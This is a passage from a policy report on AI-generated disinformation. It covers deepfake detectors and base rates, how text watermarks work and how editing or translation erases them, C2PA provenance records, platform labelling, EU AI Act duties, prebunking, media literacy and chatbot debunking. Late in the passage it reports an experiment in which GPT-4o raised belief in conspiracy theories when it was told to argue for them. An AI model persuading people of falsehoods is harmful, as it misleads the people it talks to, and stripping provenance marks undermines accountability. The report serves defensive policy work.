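These results date from December 2024, and detectors have improved since. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retuned a simple open-source method and raised its accuracy on the images from 63% to 81%. The gain is bigger than it looks, because about 63% of the images were fake, and software that labelled every image fake would have scored the same 63%. But generators have improved too. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a set of images chosen because they had fooled people. Leading detectors do little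 better than chance on them. In another benchmark, simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

### Why most flagged files may be genuine

When fakes are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections, as can also happen with software that looks for fake accounts. Suppose 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine videos, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged videos are fake.

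The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who receives 100 suspicious videos, half of them fake. It would flag about 48 fakes and two or three genuine videos, so a flag would be right 95% of the time. It is also good at clearing videos. In the first example, only five of the 9,410 videos it didn't flag were fake.

The best commercial image detector that Chandra and colleagues tested caught 71% of fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies that it wrongly flagged only about 1% of genuine images. But on a feed where 1% of images are fake, it would flag 71 fakes and about 99 genuine images in every 10,000. If a platform automatically labelled every flagged image as fake, most of the labels would be wrong. Each wrong label would also give anyone caught in a genuine picture an official-looking reason to call it fake, which adds to the liar's dividend.

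### Can people tell?

People can often spot careless fakes, such as the AI videos from Storm-1516 and Operation Overload. But Chandra and colleagues cite an international study from 2023 as evidence that people can generally no longer tell AI-generated media from real media.

Trained analysts do better, mainly because they investigate the source as well as the file. The analysts who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 searched for original footage and read fact-checks before deciding. When their leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the two verdicts differed for 6.6% of videos and 9% of images. Chandra and colleagues infer from this that analysts are at least 90% accurate, but both verdicts could be wrong even where they agree.

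Visual inspection was less dependable in *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of social media posts by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026). Three researchers with long experience of AI content judged 500 posts and found no clear sign of AI in five that carried an AI label from the platform.

### Watermarks in text

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a simple way to hide a signal in those choices. Before each word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves. The split looks random, but the same key and previous word always produce the same division. The software then makes words in one half more likely.

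Suppose the text so far is "The minister", the next word has four candidates, and the software triples the weight of favoured words.

| Next word | Original probability | Favoured? | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 40% | No | 40 | 20% |
| announced | 30% | Yes | 90 | 45% |
| claimed | 20% | Yes | 60 | 30% |
| denied | 10% | No | 10 | 5% |

The chance of a favoured word rises from 50% to 75%, and a reader would notice nothing odd about "The minister announced".

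Anyone with the key can rebuild the division for each word and count the favoured ones. In a text of T words written without the key, about half should be favoured by luck. If G is the actual number, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count. An unmarked 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the count is 140, z is 40 ÷ 7.1, or about 5.7. An unmarked text would score that high less than once in ten million times. A checker who flagged only texts with z above 4 would wrongly flag about one in 30,000 unmarked texts, a far lower rate than any of the detectors above achieved.

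Editing weakens the signal quickly, because each count depends on two neighbouring words. If someone replaces 30% of the words at random, both words survive in only 49% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7). The surplus of favoured words falls from 40 to about 20 and the z-score falls to 2.8, so the text passes as unmarked. Translation replaces every word, so it should remove this kind of watermark. This is a serious drawback because networks such as Falsos Amigos routinely paraphrase and translate.

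The watermark is also harder to detect in short texts, such as social media posts. An 800-word article with 30% of its words replaced would still score about 5.5, but an untouched 50-word post with the original share of favoured words would score only 2.8. Detection is also weak where the next word is almost certain, as in a standard phrase or a quotation, because the software has little room to favour one word over another.

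If a company publishes the key to its watermark, an operator can edit a text until the watermark disappears, or write a text that falsely appears to come from the company's model. If the company keeps the key secret, everyone else has to rely on the company to check texts.

Image watermarks spread a signal across the pixels, and some survive ordinary handling well. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to four platforms and downloaded them again. Most of the marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own companies' marks. This is encouraging for routine compression, but the experiment did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

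### Signed provenance records

The main system for provenance records is C2PA, named after the industry group that publishes its specification, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a list of statements about a file, such as which device made it, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. It ties the list to the file's contents with a cryptographic hash and signs it, so viewers' software can detect any later change to the file or the list.

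Anyone can delete the whole C2PA record from a file, which then looks ordinary. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record even when nobody intends to. The specification also makes using C2PA voluntary, and Leica released the first consumer camera with it only in October 2023. Most genuine pictures therefore have no record, so a missing record is not evidence that a picture is fake.

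A valid provenance record doesn't prove that content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that trust in the content depends on trust in whoever signed it. If an operator hired actors to stuff a ballot box and filmed them with a signing camera, the record would correctly show that the footage came from a real camera and involved no AI, even though the scene was staged.

Allied cyber agencies recommend the technique despite these limits. In the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), the American, Australian, Canadian and British agencies urge wide adoption and advise organisations on preserving provenance information. They favour "durable" credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint (a compact description of how the file looks or sounds). If a platform strips the record, software can use either one to find a stored copy of it. The British and Canadian agencies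 have since published a report on how organisations can show the public where their information comes from, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Agencies Push for Digital Trust Amid AI Era*.

A government's best use of digital signatures is probably to sign its own announcements. A journalist could then check whether a video of a defence minister declaring mobilisation came from the ministry. Signing wouldn't help with a supposedly leaked recording of an allied general, because a real leak would have no official signature either.

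### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable marks. A day later, the researchers checked the uploads for AI labels.

| Platform | Files uploaded | Files labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
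| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. They labelled every file from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from Kling, a Chinese generator. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the OpenAI files, although those files carried several kinds of mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads. The newer results are better, but the two tests used different files, so part of the improvement may not be real.

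The platforms did worse with other people's posts. The researchers searched for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and found 43 deepfakes among 400 posts. The platforms had labelled only 14 (33%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about a fifth to nearly a half, and the researchers may have missed the best fakes. The gap between 33% and 61% could be because some people remove the marks before posting or use tools that add none.

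A label may also be hard to see. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the wider sample appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open.

### What labels do to belief

In experiments, labels have made people doubt a fake, made them doubt everything or made no difference. The results differ partly because the experiments test different things.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read arguments about four policy proposals. Some saw a label saying that AI or a person had written the message, and 94.6% of those participants believed it. The label had no significant effect on how much the message changed their views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they intended to share it. That isn't unreasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a photograph's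 value as evidence depends on a camera having been there.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative sample of British adults, people who saw an AI label on an article thought it less accurate, though the label had limited effects beyond that. Lowering perceived accuracy helps only if the article is false. An AI label doesn't indicate whether an article is false, so a ministry's accurate press release might lose credibility along with propaganda.

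Putting warning labels on some content can also make people find unlabelled content more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted even after the labelling policy was explained to participants. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labelling AI images reduced belief in false claims illustrated with them, but made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. It also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

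Labelling some deepfakes can make unlabelled ones more believable, and this effect matters more when platforms miss most of the fakes. Suppose platforms label 33 of 100 deepfakes and each label reduces belief by ten percentage points. If the other 67 each gain more than five points because they have no label, the labels do more harm than good. Five points is only a break-even figure, because nobody has measured the balance on a real platform.

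Changing the wording of labels could help. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels warning of possible deception discouraged people from sharing misinformation more than labels that only mentioned AI. But while a platform can apply an "AI-generated" label automatically, somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading, which brings back the disputes over who decides what is true.

### What EU law requires

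Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duties between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them for purposes that are not purely private. The table uses the current text from the European Commission's *Article 50* and the dates from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
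| Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

Lawmakers postponed only the marking duty, and only for older systems. That four-month delay has now ended. Content from before August does not need a mark, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

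The duties have large exceptions. Satirical and artistic deepfakes need only a discreet disclosure. AI-written news needs none if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, an exception that a fake news site could easily claim. Providers must make their marks robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Private individuals are exempt when they act for purely personal reasons. The law firm William Fry says this exception is narrow and wouldn't cover sharing a deepfake of a local politician to criticise their decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues think the exception could exempt many social media users.

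Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) "strongly" encourage them to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act lists labelling deepfakes among the ways a large platform can reduce risks, but doesn't make it compulsory. So even if a company marks every picture it generates, as the law requires, a platform could strip most of those marks without breaching the AI Act.

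Providers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for signed metadata and a hidden watermark that is hard to remove, according to the law firm PLMJ. Signatories also promise not to remove existing marks from material that users feed into their systems, according to the press standards body IPTC. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI were not on the European Commission's list of signatories, but companies that haven't signed still have to obey the law.

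### Models that leave no mark

A hostile state can avoid all of this by downloading an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, and running it on its own computers. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists this among the main reasons provenance schemes fail. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model makes a picture, the operator can leave that program out.

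Article 50 of the EU AI Act still applies to systems under open-source licences, according to Conventus Law's account of the draft guidelines, which also encouraged developers to build marking into the model itself. Marking built in this way would be harder to switch off, but someone with the weights can keep training the model until its behaviour changes, as people already do to remove safety training. The Commission's final guidelines also cover deployers outside the EU who post deepfakes on the open internet, but a Moscow contractor under EU sanctions is unlikely to label its content because of them.

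The objection holds for careful operators, but some operators use commercial tools and leave obvious traces, like the prompts in Falsos Amigos's file names. Marks could help investigators catch them, at least for a while. If labels began to shrink their audiences, these operators would have good reason to switch to unmarked models, so today's results may overstate what marking can achieve in the long run.

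Investigators can still check unmarked fakes using detectors, searches for the original footage and evidence about the accounts that posted them. Account evidence doesn't depend on how the content was made, so it also helps with old photographs given false captions, which make up much disinformation. A provenance record could help with these too, by showing that a picture said to be from this week's riot is years old, but only if the photographer used a signing camera and every platform along the way kept the record.

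## Does preparing the public make it harder to deceive?

Preparing the public makes people somewhat harder to deceive, at least for a while. Most of the measured gains are small, and researchers disagree about whether training sharpens people's judgement or mainly makes them more suspicious. Conversations with a chatbot change beliefs much more, but only among people who agree to talk to one. All these methods can work against human-made lies as well as AI fakes.

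| Method | How it works | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | Warns people that someone may try to mislead them, and takes apart a harmless example | Recognising manipulation, and so believing and sharing less of it |
| Media literacy teaching | Trains people to check sources and find reliable ones | Better recognition and habits, and trust in sources that deserve it |
| Debunking | Corrects a false claim after it has spread | Less belief in that claim |
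| Corrective chatbot conversation | Answers a person's own reasons for believing a claim | Less belief, even among committed believers |

Success at one of these aims doesn't guarantee success at another. A voter may recognise a scare tactic and share the post anyway.

In *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, Bateman and Jackson (2024) reviewed ten kinds of policy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They found none that was at once well studied, very effective and easy to scale. That still looks right. Researchers have since tested prebunking in many more countries, measured how quickly it wears off and argued over what it improves. Bateman and Jackson mentioned that AI might help fact-checkers work faster, but the first large trial of corrective conversations with chatbots came out eight months after their review.

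### Prebunking videos

Prebunking is modeled on vaccination. Viewers get a warning that manipulation is coming, then see a weakened example of it along with a refutation. Some versions target a particular claim, while others teach viewers to recognize a technique, such as blaming one group for a complicated problem. Teaching people to recognize techniques suits governments that don't want to rule on what is true.

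For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, using jokes and cartoon clips as examples. In six trials, nearly 6,500 people watched one of these or a neutral video, then judged ten invented posts. The videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.5, a random viewer would outscore a random non-viewer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the video had no effect. The videos had smaller effects on what people said they would share, from 0.10 to 0.34 standard deviations.

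The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched them. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one multiple-choice question, which asked what technique a headline used. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos. The improvement was 0.09 on the Cohen's h scale, so the share of correct answers rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This was just below 0.10, which the team had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. Fewer than one in 20 of the viewers whom YouTube asked seem to have answered, and they may have been more attentive than the rest. The study shows that a cheap advertisement can help people spot a manipulation technique within a day of seeing it. It did not measure whether they believed or shared less misinformation.

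A much larger campaign followed before the 2024 European elections. Google and the non-profit Moonshot made videos about scapegoating, missing context and personal attacks, and the videos reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Google's own surveys found an average improvement of 1.53%. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the videos in autumn 2024 on about 19,700 people aged 45 or over, an age group that earlier trials had mostly missed. The effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations.

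At the low end, the effect is very small. On a seven-point scale of manipulativeness, people who had not seen the scapegoating video rated manipulative posts 0.63 points higher than ordinary ones. The 50-second video widened that gap to roughly 0.8 points, and a 20-second version had no detectable effect on it. Only about 3% of participants remembered seeing the video online in the previous three months, though the campaign had run in just five of the 12 countries.

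Evidence about real behaviour is weaker. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that targeted 967,640 X users with advertisements containing either a prebunking video or a neutral one. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. In the first of their two campaigns, links to unreliable sites made up about 0.47% of the links in both groups. But X showed the videos to only about 7.5% of the users targeted. If the prebunking video had cut its viewers' sharing of unreliable links by a fifth, the average across the whole group would have fallen by only 1.5%, which would be easy to miss. The researchers rightly treat the result as inconclusive. They could also produce significant effects in either direction by changing the number of hours they compared, which is a good reason to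 be wary of field studies that choose this period afterwards.

### How quickly it wears off

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants, which followed people for about a month. The table gives the results, in standard deviations, for a written message about climate science and for *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation.

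| Time since the intervention | Written message | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8 or 9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| 29 days | 0.28 | No clear effect |
| 29 days, with a reminder after 8 or 9 days | 0.48 | No clear effect |

The effect of videos could also last a month. People's memory of the lesson predicted how long the effect lasted better than their motivation to resist misinformation did. A reminder seemed to help with the written message, although the difference (0.48 versus 0.28) could be chance. According to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, effects have lasted three months or more when people got brief reminders. A government that wants to protect an election would therefore do better to run and repeat a campaign in the final weeks than to rely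 on one from the previous year.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The main objection to this training is that it may teach people to doubt everything. To test that, researchers must measure belief in true items as well as false ones. Discernment is belief in true items minus belief in false ones.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
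| Training that sharpens judgement | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Training that only spreads doubt | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Both kinds of training cut belief in false headlines by ten points, so they would look equally effective in a trial that tested only false headlines. But the people who simply became more doubtful are no better at telling true from false. They may well be worse off, because most news is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines they see are true, they will reject 9.5 more true headlines and only 0.5 more false ones. Widespread doubt also adds to the liar's dividend.

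The subtraction can itself mislead, as Altay and Pfänder point out, because it mixes up ability with a general tendency to say "false". Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on wartime radar operators, separates the two. It measures ability as

d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the untrained group, d′ = 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.51. Imagine that these people became so strict that they believed only 10% of false headlines, with no change in ability. They would then believe about 22% of true ones. Their discernment score would drop from 20 points to 12, even though they were exactly as good at telling the difference as before.

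This distinction started a long dispute. In 2023 two critics of prebunking games reanalysed data from the researchers who developed the method, and found that players had become more sceptical of all news but no better at telling reliable from unreliable news. A second team found the same with new data a year later. Stafford describes both studies in *Helping people spot misinformation*. The method's supporters replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, and found that games and videos made people better at telling the two apart without making them more sceptical overall.

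Another pooled analysis came to the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* used individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, and *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports that prebunking and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling which ones were false. Paying people for correct answers improved their ability to tell, which suggests that some of them could already tell the difference but weren't trying very hard.

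These studies are large, but their size doesn't settle the matter. Stafford notes that all 33 of the supporters' experiments came from their own extended research group, so a flaw in the shared test material would affect every one. In the European trial, Biddlestone and colleagues found that their videos left ratings of ordinary posts unchanged, which counts against the charge that the videos make people suspicious of everything. But the trial's posts show what a flaw in the material might look like. One manipulative post blamed the failure of local businesses on teenagers' shopping addiction, with an exclamation mark, and its ordinary counterpart was a dry statistic about shopping addiction. Real propaganda is often less obvious. A forged news report in a calm tone uses none of the techniques in the videos, and a true report may be full of emotional language.

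Prebunking therefore probably helps people recognise the techniques it teaches, but it is still unclear whether it makes them better at telling true news from false.

### Teaching media literacy

RUSI's *The Need for a Strategic Approach to Disinformation and AI-Driven Threats* (2024) calls education from a young age one of the most effective ways to combat disinformation, but cites no trial. Bateman and Jackson found significant evidence that training can help people identify false stories and unreliable sources, though one course's success is little evidence that another will work.

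Teaching lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what trusted sources say about it, has some of the best results. At one American college, 12% of students read laterally before training and more than half did afterwards. A similar course in California still had an effect after five weeks. Older lessons taught pupils to look for spelling mistakes and clumsy design, which are poor clues now that anyone can produce a polished site cheaply.

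The longest follow-up comes from Ukraine, where a programme called Learn to Discern has trained volunteers since 2015 to teach media literacy in their own communities. Eighteen months later, people who took the course were still more likely to check several sources. But their ability to identify accurate stories hadn't improved, and they remained distrustful of the media as a whole. Critics of prebunking fear this pattern. Bateman and Jackson conclude that courses should give people confidence that they can find good information, as well as lists of things to distrust.

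Results from elsewhere are mixed. Democratic Erosion's *How effective are media literacy interventions at countering misinformation* (2024) reviewed nine randomised trials in poorer countries and found that the training worked in some cases but not all. A review by Gopalan et al. (2026) of research on misinformation in education found that media literacy programmes showed some promise, but mostly against online misinformation.

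Schools can reach nearly everyone of school age, but doing so takes years, and many teachers lack the skills themselves. Voluntary courses are quicker to set up but mostly attract people who are already careful. Neither route easily reaches older adults, who seem more likely than the young to share false stories on Facebook.

### Corrections and chatbot conversations

Ordinary debunking is more effective than its reputation. Bateman and Jackson found a large body of research showing that fact-checks can correct specific false beliefs, and little sign that they make people hold those beliefs more firmly. But many people who saw the original claim never see the correction, and a claim can keep influencing people after they accept that it is false. A standard fact-check also can't address every believer's particular reasons.

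Talking with a chatbot can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a model since superseded, then argued against that evidence in three rounds lasting about eight minutes. A control group discussed something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another, a drop of about a fifth. In the first experiment, 27% of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later.

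In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the paper's public data. They released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The precise figures from 2024 now deserve less confidence, but the finding has held up.

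Later experiments covered subjects closer to governments' concerns. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong did. Appealing to their values worked no better than giving them information.

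*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories that emerged right after two crises, including the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, even though there is little evidence for a chatbot to cite so soon after an event. People who had discussed that attempt with the chatbot were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second attempt, so a correction may sometimes work like a prebunk.

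The evidence seems to matter more than the fact that a machine presents it. *Just the facts* reports an experiment that tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and most of the changes did not eliminate the reduction in conspiracy beliefs. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that the conversation also reduced these beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human.

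AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 3,996 Americans who were unsure about one. With standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued in favour. When the model was told to use only accurate information, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall was still 11.0. A follow-up conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase, bringing belief slightly below where it had started.

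The obvious problem is getting people to use the chatbot, as it is for chatbots that spread propaganda. People who are sure of a theory have little reason to seek out a machine that will argue with them. If a million people believe a false story, 1% of them agree to a conversation and a quarter of those fall below the midpoint of the belief scale, then 2,500 people have changed their minds. The conversations also worked better on people who already trusted institutions and AI, which the most committed believers are unlikely to do. Ministries could make matters worse by running the chatbot themselves, since many citizens would object to a government machine that argued them out of their opinions.

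### Programmes or trust?

Governments often cite Finland, Sweden, Taiwan and Ukraine as models of a prepared public. Finnish schools teach media literacy from an early age. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency runs training and exercises. Taiwan has been a target of Chinese influence operations for years, and people there can forward a suspicious message to a chatbot that replies with answers written by volunteers. Ukraine has its community courses, and Alliance4Europe also points to a 2024 prebunking campaign there.

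None of this shows that the programmes caused the resilience. Finland and Sweden also have good schools, strong public broadcasters and high trust, so they would probably resist disinformation better than most countries even without the programmes. Public trust in institutions may also make it easier to set up such programmes and get people to take part. In Ukraine and Taiwan, the resilience may instead come from living beside an openly hostile neighbour, which gives people good reason to be suspicious of what it tells them.

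An invented example shows how badly a simple comparison between countries can mislead. The figures are discernment scores.

| | No programme | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low-trust country | 20 points | 23 points |
| High-trust country | 35 points | 41 points |

A minister in the low-trust country, which has no programme, sees the 21-point gap between the two countries and decides to copy the other's lessons. They would add three points there. They add six in the high-trust country, and the chatbot trial's results for people who trusted institutions suggest that lessons might really work better where trust is high, but most of the gap still comes from trust.

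Researchers could separate the effect of lessons from that of trust by introducing a programme in randomly chosen towns or schools a few years before the rest. Both groups would share the same broadcaster, politics and national level of trust, so a lasting difference in discernment would be good evidence that the lessons work. Researchers could also compare groups within one country that had the same lessons but trust institutions to different degrees, such as a linguistic minority and the majority. If discernment followed trust rather than teaching, that would mean the lessons had little effect. A scandal that suddenly lowered trust while the curriculum stayed the same would provide another, less controlled test.

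It also matters which institution people trust. Finns, for example, trust their public broadcaster more than the state. A trial could send the same correction to some people under the broadcaster's name and to others under a ministry's name, and measure how many in each group believed it. More people would probably believe the broadcaster, but that trust also gives forgers a reason to impersonate it. Operation Overload already impersonates news organisations, and a convincing forgery might do the most damage where people trust the real organisation. The trial could therefore include a forged bulletin to test whether people who trust the broadcaster can recognise a fake.
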